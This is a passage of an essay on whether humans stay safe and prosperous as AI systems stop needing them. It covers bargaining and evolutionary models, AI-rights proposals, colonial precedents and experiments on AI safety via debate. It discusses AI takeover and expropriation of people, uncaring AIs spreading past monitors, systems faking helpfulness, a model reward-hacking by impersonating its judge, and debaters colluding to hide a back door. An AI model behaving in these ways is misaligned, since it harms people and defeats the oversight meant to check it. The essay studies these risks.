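This kind of leverage also shrinks if the AI economy grows and the damage people can do does not. If output rises tenfold and people can still destroy only 15 units, γ falls to 0.015 and the sum to 0.115. Mohseni assumes something like this will happen. It might not if people kept control of, say, a power grid that everything ran on, because the damage they could do would then grow with the economy.

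### When AI systems bid for people

People can get at most 1 − θ, and a single AI with strong bargaining power could give them much less. If 5 percent of the resources is enough to keep people working, and they would have even less without a deal, the AI need not offer more than about 5 percent. If the resources have become five times as productive, that share yields a quarter of what people had before AI.

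Rivalry helps people here. Suppose two AI systems want to work with people, people can work with only one of them, and θ is 0.6. The loser would produce 60 units on its own, so each system raises its offer until winning would also leave it with 60 units. The bidding stops at 40 percent, which gives people twice what they had before AI.

| θ | Largest share bidding can give people | Compared with their resources before AI |
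|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 times as much |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | twice as much |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | the same |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | half |
| 1 | 0 | nothing |

Adding more bidders does not change these numbers. As with the landowners who owned machines, competition sets the price of what people supply but does not create a need for it.

Rivalry could still matter a great deal for a while. Mohseni traced a hypothetical transition in which people need a third of the resources and the AI population gains bargaining power as it becomes more independent. Exchange could in principle keep people above their baseline until θ reached 0.67, but it stopped doing so at about 0.34 because a single AI population could demand too large a share. Competing AI bidders could have protected people between those two points.

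The bidding result leaves out some of the ways rivalry goes wrong. It assumes that the losing AI goes away and works alone, but a losing rival can attack the weaker party instead, as the French and their allies did when they destroyed Pickawillany for trading with the British. It also assumes that the bidders never combine. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, and people would then again get only what that party chose to offer.

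### Which people get paid

The bidding result also depends on treating all of humanity as one seller. When Mohseni drops that assumption, he finds that people who can be undercut gain nothing, like the three workers who wanted two jobs. If an AI population needed one crew to repair its data centres and could choose among ten equally skilled crews, the crew it hired would be no better off than without a deal, even if the data centres would fail without repairs.

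He analyses the case of several AIs facing one human seller separately from that of several human sellers facing one AI. With several of each, the outcome would probably depend on which side was scarcer, as in the market for gloves.

Suppliers avoid being undercut if they control a chokepoint, for instance by forming a coalition that no one can get around, but the gains then go to the coalition. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI population depends on. This group stays above its baseline until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. The rest of the population needs the AI to care about them a great deal by the time θ is 0.5. The gap comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If the majority matched the small group on both, it would not need the AI's care at θ = 0.5.

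### Which AI systems spread

An AI that cares about people may give them more than it has to, but competition can work against such systems. In Mohseni's model, variants of AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If a caring variant leaves people a fifth of its resources and an uncaring variant keeps everything, the uncaring one grows faster unless someone penalizes it.

Suppose that monitors catch uncaring variants 30 percent of the time and take away half their resources. Uncaring variants then lose 15 percent on average and still spread. If the monitors catch them 80 percent of the time, they lose 40 percent on average and die out. In general, uncaring variants spread when their average loss is smaller than the share that caring variants leave to people. Developers who retire a bad model and customers who leave it also count as monitors, so people can impose the penalty while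 they still choose which systems to use.

If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, there is a tipping point. Monitors that would catch 80 percent if all of them cared catch only 40 percent once half the population is uncaring. The average penalty is then 0.2, which equals what caring variants give up. If the uncaring share rises any further, the uncaring variants take over.

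In the invented transition, four-fifths of the variants started out almost perfectly caring. People on average fell below their baseline at a θ of about 0.78 when the mix of variants stayed the same, and at about 0.36 when uncaring variants could spread quickly.

A few generous AIs can't make up for the rest, because each caring AI would rather another one support people. If one AI already feeds people, the others get what they wanted and can put their own resources into growing. The generous AI then controls less and less of the economy. Mohseni shows that if even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to their baseline or below it.

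### Support that goes to the systems that help

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, both at MIT, studied whether people could make it advantageous for AI systems to care about them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, AI systems belong to families that share software and infrastructure, such as the copies of one company's model, so a single failure can hit a whole family at once. Helping people uses resources, so a family that helps grows more slowly when nothing fails. After a failure, though, people may choose to repair the systems that helped them.

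Suppose failures strike in one training cycle out of 20 and helping people uses a tenth of a system's resources. If people repair only the systems that helped, and systems can't repair themselves, a family in which no system helps dies out at the first failure. A family in which every system helps survives, but it gives up a tenth of its resources even in cycles without a failure. In the long run, the family that grows fastest is one in which half the systems help people.

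This works only if people can tell which systems helped. If they repair 80 percent of the helpful systems and 20 percent of the others, the best share of helpers falls from 50 to 18 percent. If they repair fewer than about 74 percent of the helpful ones and correspondingly more of the others, it falls to zero. Helping is then no longer worthwhile for the AI systems, even if they need human repairs as much as ever. Making people richer and better at repairs is not enough of a reason to help, because the unhelpful families benefit from that too.

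Self-repair has a similar effect. In the same example, even if people judge perfectly, helping is no longer worthwhile for systems once they can repair themselves a little over half as well as people can repair them. This can happen without new technology if the number of AI systems grows. With twice as many systems and the same number of repairers, each system can expect half as much human help.

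People may also stop checking which systems deserve support. Checking takes time and money, and everyone gains from the result, including people who never check, so each person is better off leaving it to others. Lo and Zhao find that careful support can last if those who provide it get some extra benefit themselves, but usually only if enough people are already doing it.

Lo and Zhao show how very harsh penalties on bad systems could backfire if people sometimes misjudge which systems are bad, although Mohseni's result might suggest making the penalties as harsh as possible. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 percent, and inspectors wrongly penalize one honest helper in ten but never catch a faker. If the penalty takes away 30 percent of a system's remaining growth, honest helpers keep an average of 87.3 percent of their possible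 growth and fakers keep 85 percent, so honest helpers grow faster. If it takes away 90 percent, honest helpers keep only 81.9 percent, and fakers grow faster.

Even where helpfulness survives, there may be too little of it. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that began identically and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52 percent of these histories, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations.

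Much of this may not apply to the next few decades. In Lo and Zhao's examples of what happens after people lose control over which systems get copied, the mix of AI systems took between 600 and 2,200 training cycles to approach its long-run level. At their assumed pace, that is at least 12 human generations. Developers can deliberately change their models' behaviour much faster. Lo and Zhao also say that the key quantities are hard to estimate and that their thresholds are not forecasts.

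### Would an AI that needs nothing bother to harm people?

Both models imply trouble for people once AI systems no longer need them. But according to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. The recovery of whales after people stopped wanting their oil supports this.

Mohseni accepts the point if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. People would then keep their baseline, although the relationship would no longer benefit both sides. But the AI could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy, as the data centre's owner outbid the doctor. Property law might protect people if someone enforced it.

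Barnett also argued that it would take few resources to satisfy people. Mohseni agrees about people who want only to consume. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care about them to some extent, because accepting correction means giving up part of what it is trying to achieve.

The disagreement depends partly on whether the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it as it grows more capable. If they are, Mohseni finds that an independent AI must care about people almost as much as possible before it will leave them as well off as they were. He measures care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on people's welfare compared with its own goal. In simulated cases where the AI was strong in every respect, the typical weight required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them. The exact numbers depend on the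 units he chose, but the assumption about goals makes a large difference. He points out that almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources, though nobody can yet say what goals such an AI would have.

Treating the AI side as one party matters less here, because several independent AIs that don't need people would have no reason to compete for their help. If AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and how everyone else fares depends on how much that person cares about them.

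### Would a little care be enough?

Some people think even slight care for humanity would lead a powerful AI to save it, because doing so would take so little of the AI's resources. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this case in reply to Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that an advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and be almost certain that people would never seriously inconvenience it. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would then decide the matter. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly*, an online discussion of the dispute, he thought AI might plausibly be somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals.

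Yudkowsky argued against the broader claim that AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77. A billionaire who can easily afford to give a stranger $77 still won't do it unless he wants to. Some readers replied that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift.

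A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly 20 times humanity's current energy use. That would be enough to keep everyone alive, though perhaps indoors under lamps. Leaving the Earth all its sunlight would require giving up about 450 times as much.

Whether an AI that cares slightly about people would leave them anything also depends on how much it values each additional unit of resources. Suppose a unit can produce either 100 units of what the AI wants or at most 5 units of human welfare, and the AI gives its own goals a weight of 99 percent and human welfare 1 percent. Keeping the unit is worth 99 to the AI and giving it to people is worth at most 0.05, so it keeps the unit. It makes the same choice with the next unit, however rich it already is. But if each extra unit is worth less to the AI than the one before, an AI that owns nearly everything gains almost nothing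 from taking the rest, and a little care is enough for it to leave the rest to people.

Soares doubts the care would be of the right kind. He wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around because some people like them, and that people would be safe with an AI that liked having them around more than anything it could make from their atoms. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead turn them into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a slight interest in people might likewise prefer to remake them.

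Competition among AIs would erode slight care only very slowly. In Mohseni's model, an uncaring variant outgrows a caring one by whatever fraction the caring one gives away. If that fraction is a trillionth, the uncaring variant needs roughly a trillion rounds of growth to pull clearly ahead.

Rivalry among AI systems is more dangerous to people when the systems are fighting to survive. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* asked how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for meat. An AI at war with its rivals might face a similar choice about harming people.

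Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. In *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia where existing humans*, he attributed most of that risk to causes other than simple indifference, including spite, goals that sparing people would hinder, fighting during the takeover, and AIs that care a little about people but fail to coordinate on sparing them.

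## Would rules that AI systems keep among themselves cover people?

Few retired people could defend their savings by force, and many can no longer do work that an employer wants. Others leave those savings alone, mostly without special affection for the owners. Theft is illegal, and the same law protects everyone's money.

The economist Robin Hanson hoped that law would let people live safely among much more capable machines. In a 2009 post, *Prefer Law To Values*, he compared that future to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want the locals to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights." If AI systems used the same law with people as among themselves, people could live on the income from their property, and in a rich enough world even a small income would buy a comfortable life.

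Rivalry among AI systems could help even people who have nothing to offer them. Competing AI systems would need some law to stop them from robbing one another, and the same law would cover people as fellow owners of property. Hanson therefore wanted today's legal institutions to last into the age of AI. But AI systems could have one law for themselves and another for people, so they would need a reason to keep a single law for everyone.

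### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi argues that the strong leave the property of the weak alone out of fear for their own. His example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterward, and people would stop working and investing.

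Suppose ten AIs own 90 percent of everything in equal shares, and people own the other 10 percent. If the AIs take people's property and divide it equally, each one's share rises from 9 percent to 10, but the others might then take everything it has. An AI that puts the chance of this at 5 percent expects to keep 9.5 percent, so it gains from the theft. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it expects to keep only 8 percent and would rather leave people alone. The break-even chance is 10 percent, the same as people's share of the property. If people owned half of everything, the AIs would hold back only if each put the chance above 50 percent.

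The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and the damage to the economy, both of which would help protect people. Alaska is an easy case because its trillion dollars is less than 1 percent of American wealth. Even a small fear of being next would outweigh a share of that trillion.

Assadi's evidence for the economic damage is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, seized peasants' crops and banned private trade. The economy collapsed and Lenin retreated from these policies, although Russia was also fighting a civil war. But the Bolsheviks took from nearly everyone who had anything, so nearly everyone had reason to be afraid. A government that robs one clearly marked group frightens fewer people. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast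 and into camps. Many lost farms and businesses, but other Americans kept investing.

Assadi also recalls Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who regretted not speaking out when the Nazis came for others. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. As Assadi says, persecution did spread in his case, but Niemöller felt safe until it did, and AIs might make the same mistake.

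### Rules that would leave people out

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if the AIs can switch to another rule that protects them just as well. He considers three such rules: property rights for a single dominant AI, for whoever is superhumanly good at coordinating, or for all AIs and nobody else.

A single dominant AI would have no other owners to frighten. One might emerge if AI systems improved their own software fast enough. In economists' models, this depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If the answer is above one, each improvement speeds up the next. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that it has been above one in recent AI research, but that progress would slow if developers had to manage without new chips or outside data. He puts the chance of an explosion in which progress keeps accelerating at 5 to 10 percent.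 Since he last edited the essay in January 2026, the share of research that developers say their AI systems do has risen a lot, which is a reason to put the chance higher, though the limit on chips remains.

AIs with superhuman ability to coordinate might agree to respect only each other. Assadi replies that organizations of very different sophistication already live under the same law. Amazon has far better lawyers and software than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his cart. However, Amazon doesn't control the courts or the police, whereas AIs that ran everything would.

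Assadi doubts that AIs would unite just because they are all AIs. He expects them to work for years in organizations that include people, so alliances would include both, and he finds the values of today's models close to his own. He thinks denying AIs any rights would be the most likely way to unite them against people. He compares this to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people, as when Haiti's first ruler ordered the killing of the French there in 1804. He therefore wants AIs to earn wages and own property, which would give them something to lose in a revolt.

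### Peace through small contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein also want AIs to hold property, but they rely on trade instead of fear. They start with a game between people and AIs whose goals conflict. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

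A promise not to fight wouldn't help, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. Salib and Goldstein also reject a bare right not to be switched off. That right would take from people whatever it gave the AIs, so the AIs would expect people to withdraw it.

Their solution is to let AIs make ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than a surprise attack would bring. AIs would also need the right to own property, so that they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue people who damaged them. These rights would also make punishment possible, because a fine would not deter an AI that owns nothing and already expects to be shut down.

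The example leaves out impatience, which decided whether the two bakers could keep their price high. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for it would generally just mean that trade needs more exchanges to beat attacking, but if the two sides are impatient enough, no number of exchanges will do. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even endless trade adds up to only 3,000, so attacking is still better. Trade is better only if the loss per exchange is below 0.06 percent, which is easy to meet if the two sides trade many times a day and hard if they trade once a year. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium in their model, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. So even with contracts, peace requires each side to trust the other to choose it.

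Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that are roughly a match for people, a group they expect to be large. The argument leaves out AIs that people can reliably control, as well as those that could reliably overpower everyone and might need nothing from people. Salib and Goldstein say that private law rights would produce no safety if people had nothing to offer.

They think people might have something to offer for a long time because of comparative advantage, the principle behind Noah Smith's example of the doctor. But this works only if AIs are short of something that people don't need to live. An AI short of chips might pay people to look after its servers, while one short of energy would have reason to seize the power supply. Their argument therefore applies only while people are useful. Assadi claims his would hold even when people live entirely off their property.

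### The farmer and the hen

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They imagine two AIs agreeing on what each of them owns and promising not to touch the other's property without a deal. Nothing in the agreement requires them to treat most of the Earth as belonging to people. If one AI then robbed people, the other would have no reason to distrust it, just as seeing a farmer take eggs from a hen gives nobody reason to think he steals from his neighbours.

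They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions. They are confident that this arrangement would not last, though they don't claim to know how or when the human residents would take over.

If AIs could inspect each other's minds, they might not need to judge one another by how they treat people. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs might even merge into one agent that pursues a combination of their goals. They would then need no law to keep the peace among themselves, and would have no reason to preserve human legal institutions for their own use.

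The hen example shows that someone can rob an outsider without alarming insiders. But no farmer has ever lived under a law that treated hens as owners, whereas AIs may spend years under a law that treats people as owners. They would have to agree to change it, and that agreement itself might worry some of them. The mice example also fits poorly, because mice never understood the city's laws and couldn't have enforced them even at the start, while people wrote their own laws and still enforce them.

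A comparison between human societies, which Daniel Kokotajlo made in an online discussion of Hanson's argument, might be closer. He wrote that European powers fought each other constantly and still divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America. A Native American who had expected the laws that Europeans kept among themselves to protect his nation would have been disastrously wrong. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay on European conquests, Kokotajlo (2020) had cautioned that he was no historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI.

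At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, rival governments agreed on how a power should announce and occupy a new claim on the African coast, and no African ruler took part. European lawyers of the time commonly held that only "civilized" states had full rights under international law. A few outsiders did gain a place in this system. Japan rewrote its laws on European models and built a modern army, and by 1899 Western residents had lost their exemption from Japanese courts. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory but stayed independent, partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies.

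### Cherokee farms, Tasmania and the Indian princes

Assadi argues that conquerors seldom took everything, and seldom benefited when they did. He considers the removal of the Cherokee a damaging mistake. He says Thomas Jefferson wanted Native peoples to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. In his view, this worked well for the Cherokee. He blames Andrew Jackson's break with the policy on racist ideology and on a lack of police to keep white settlers out, and adds that the break made other nations less willing to negotiate.

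Historians have been harder on Jefferson. Anthony Wallace, in *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999), described him as talking of friendship with Native people while working to get their land. In 1803 Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native people run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay. The year before, his administration had promised Georgia to buy out Native land there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. Removal partly continued these policies.

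Assadi is right that removal was a choice and that it was expensive. The House passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by only 102 votes to 97, and the war against the Seminoles, who refused to leave Florida, killed about 1,500 American soldiers. But the distrust that removal caused was among the nations losing their land. His argument works only if other owners also feared for their property, and white Americans did not. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and the winners expected to keep it.

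They could be confident because the law clearly distinguished Native land rights from settlers' titles. In 1823, in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the Supreme Court held that Native nations had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. Settlers got their titles from the government, so taking Cherokee land cast no doubt on those titles. The legal historian Stuart Banner argued in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that colonists had earlier often treated Native people as owners and bought land from them, and that American law reduced them to occupants as the settlers grew stronger.

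The Cherokee were part of the legal order in most ways open to them. They had treaties, a written constitution and, in 1832, a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Neither Georgia nor Jackson acted on the ruling, and Georgia did not let Cherokees testify against white people in its courts. In 1838 soldiers rounded them up to move them west, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died.

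Tasmania is Assadi's clearest case of total expropriation that served the conquerors. He writes that the colonists had no authorities to negotiate with, and that the Aboriginal Tasmanians gradually died out. Henry Reynolds disputed the first claim in *Fate of a Free People* (1995), arguing that the Aboriginal Tasmanians fought the colonists effectively in the 1820s and that a government envoy, George Augustus Robinson, then persuaded the survivors to accept terms. The government sent about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most died, largely of disease. In 1846 some of those still alive petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had kept their side of an agreement and the government had not. Assadi is wrong that the Aboriginal Tasmanians died out, since thousands of Tasmanians today descend from them, many through women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

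If Reynolds is right, there seems to have been a deal in Tasmania, and the colonists could ignore it once the Aboriginal Tasmanians had stopped fighting. That would make Tasmania a worse precedent for people than Assadi acknowledges, because he blames the outcome on the lack of anyone to make a deal with.

Assadi also points out that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. More than 500 princes still ruled about two-fifths of the subcontinent when the British left. But the British annexed princely states in the 1840s and 1850s, sometimes when a ruler died without a biological son. The Rani of Jhansi, who lost her state this way, became a leader of the rebellion of 1857. Most princes helped the British or stayed out of the fighting, and in 1858 the Crown promised to take no more of their territory. The princes' fear of being annexed next did help protect them,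 but they also had soldiers, and the British had just learned how much they needed the princes' loyalty.

India's treatment of its princes after independence is a better test, because nobody needed them any more. They gave up their states, kept their private property and received yearly payments that the new constitution guaranteed. In 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments, much as the other states could do to Alaska. The princes kept their houses, jewels and shares, subject to the same taxes and land limits as other people's property. India could withdraw a right that only princes had without alarming anyone else, but seizing their houses would have been harder because the same law protected every other homeowner.

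### Where AIs might draw the line

A rule that protects only AIs would be easy to state, and no AI would risk losing its protection by becoming human. But an AI can expect newer systems to outclass it, perhaps within months. Just as people may tolerate paying pensions partly because they expect to grow old, an AI might want a rule against robbing any owner who has become obsolete. That rule would also protect people, as the oldest generation. However, an AI could ask for a rule that protects old AIs and not people, and newer systems might see no connection between the two groups.

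AIs would find it harder to exclude people from their rules if people and AIs owned things together. A company might have human and AI shareholders and owe money to both. But AIs could quickly tell the shareholders apart using the share register, which lists them by name. Mixed ownership would protect people more if AIs relied on the same courts to settle disputes with each other, because AIs would find it harder to trust courts that ignored the human owners' claims.

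Some Cherokees in North Carolina escaped removal with the help of this kind of law. They had separated from the Cherokee Nation under an earlier treaty and claimed to be citizens of the state. William Holland Thomas, a white trader adopted by a Cherokee leader, bought land for them in his own name because it was unclear whether the state allowed them to own it. When his creditors claimed the land in the 1870s, a federal court recognized the Cherokees' right to it. Their descendants, the Eastern Band, still live there. Ordinary deeds protected them better than treaties had protected the nation, but they needed a white man to hold the deeds, and their mountain land was also less attractive to planters.

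Getting AIs to accept human law gradually, as Assadi recommends, would not guarantee that they kept obeying it. The English East India Company came to India as a trader with the Mughal emperor's permission. In 1765, after defeating the emperor in battle, it obtained his formal grant of the right to collect Bengal's taxes in return for a yearly payment. It stopped paying within about ten years, but it kept issuing coins in the emperor's name until 1835. Keeping the old legal forms for decades did not restore the emperors' power, and the British sent the last one into exile in 1858.

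Timing also affects how much AIs could gain by taking people's property. People now own nearly everything. In the example of the ten AIs, if people still owned 90 percent when the AIs became strong enough to take it, the AIs would be deterred only by at least a 90 percent chance of being the next to lose their property. Years of trade of the kind Salib and Goldstein describe would reduce the potential gain before AIs could seize people's property, but only by moving much of that property to the AIs.

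## Can a need for human judgement be built into AI systems?

People could also try to build AI systems that need them. Developers train many AI systems by reward, adjusting a system to do more of whatever earned a high score. If only a person can give the score, the system has to satisfy a person during training, however capable it becomes. But a person may not be able to tell a good answer from a convincing bad one.

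In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using rivalry to solve this. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters are the rivals, and the judge is the weaker third party whose verdict is their only source of reward.

### One debate, step by step

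In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the fast service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because Bob only had to show that Bali beats Alaska. The judge hears one line of argument instead of every fact about every destination, and can trust it only because each debater was looking for the best reply.

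The design rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate it by counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 170. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true numbers are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is false. Bob points to a half with a false count, and Alice has to split that half too. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle a huge class of questions this way. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy, since real debaters and judges make mistakes.

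Bob also has to know where the lie is. If he had to guess which half was false at each split, he would follow the lie through all ten splits only about once in a thousand debates. A debater can exploit this by dividing a question so that one part is wrong but neither side can feasibly work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem by having Bob estimate how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the false one. An honest debater can then win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates.

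### What happened when researchers tried it

The 2018 test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, chosen by the debaters. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The debaters could quote from the story, and software checked that the quotes were genuine. Debate helped both human and AI judges answer much more accurately. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser arguing for an answer, but when they could already see everything relevant, they did not consistently do better with debate than alone. So part of the gain in Khan's experiment probably came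 from the debaters giving the judges facts they lacked.

Later studies asked whether debate can correct people who start with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, and also tried AI judges. About half the human judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

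| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| AI models that had not read the story (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 76% |
| People who had not read the story (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% |
| People, about half with a false belief (Carro and colleagues) | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85% | 79% |
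| Gemma 3 4B, a small model (Carro and colleagues) | 72% | 48% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the fall for the small model was too large to be chance. The human result is only somewhat encouraging, because the judges ended up slightly above the 50% they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. The researchers paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed. In three of the five pairings, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution. In the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, it made no difference.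 The judge in those pairings also tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and the exchange of rebuttals made no measurable difference.

These experiments used finished models, but the proposal was about training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a smaller model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to cheat, and well before the end of training nearly all its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each solution, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and then stayed high. Rewarding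 the model for answers that software had confirmed as correct produced 77.3 percent accuracy.

### When the judge is persuaded instead of informed

A debater can also win by making a false claim more convincing than the true one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that in text conversations about British policy, AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, including four world champions. The debaters had picked the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. Further coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not close the gap.

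The AI seems to have had an advantage because it wrote more, averaging 294 words per message compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Opinions tended to move further in conversations with more checkable claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

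When the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later, most of the effect had worn off. That would not help a judge, who has to give a verdict straight away. But each listener heard from only one persuader, so the study is closer to the case of the single adviser than to a debate, where an equally fluent opponent could point out the false claims.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether having an opponent is enough to stop an AI debater from misleading people. They had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as legal-sounding jargon, logical fallacies or great length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers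 kept only versions that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. But training could make debaters more misleading, because it rewards them for winning.

Kenton and Janzer's critic learned to do this. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate. Limits of up to 150 words fixed that, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

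Using several judges may help too. In one of Carro and colleagues' analyses, groups of people voted separately after the debate, with confident votes counting more, and accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Letting judges discuss the case first did not raise it further. Panels of copies of a single AI model did badly, because judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer even when their own was right.

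A little evidence suggests that honesty has an advantage in debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. But the questions were matters of opinion, so the study could not show that true answers tend to win debates.

### When the debaters don't really oppose each other

A judge learns nothing from a debate if the debaters agree to hide the same thing. Debaters can also agree without planning to, so Carro and colleagues required each one to stick to its assigned line of reasoning. Models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

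Reward can create real opposition, even within one model. In Kenton and Janzer's experiment, one model played both the solver and the critic. The instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because conceding lost the debate. The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode that instruction too. They consider this a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

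The debaters are fully opposed only if they care about nothing except the verdict. Suppose a win is worth 1, and Alice has hidden a back door in a program that is worth 0.1 to both debaters. Bob gets 1 for exposing it and 0.1 for keeping quiet, so he exposes it. But if they debate repeatedly and take turns as programmer and critic, each wins about half the debates whether or not they expose each other, and silence earns both an extra 0.1 per debate. Patient debaters could keep this up for the same reason that two bakers can keep the price of bread high.

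Developers could make such a deal harder by giving the debaters no memory of earlier debates or by using a critic from another company. Mohseni similarly recommends that whoever monitors a population of AIs should come from outside it.

### Locks on chips

AI systems could also depend on people if people controlled something the systems can't run without. Chips are the usual candidate because they are physical objects that governments can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry and colleagues, 2024) discusses locks that several parties would have to open together before anyone could start a dangerous training run, as well as a register of advanced chips. The research organization RAND described chips that do a set amount of computing and then need a new licence.

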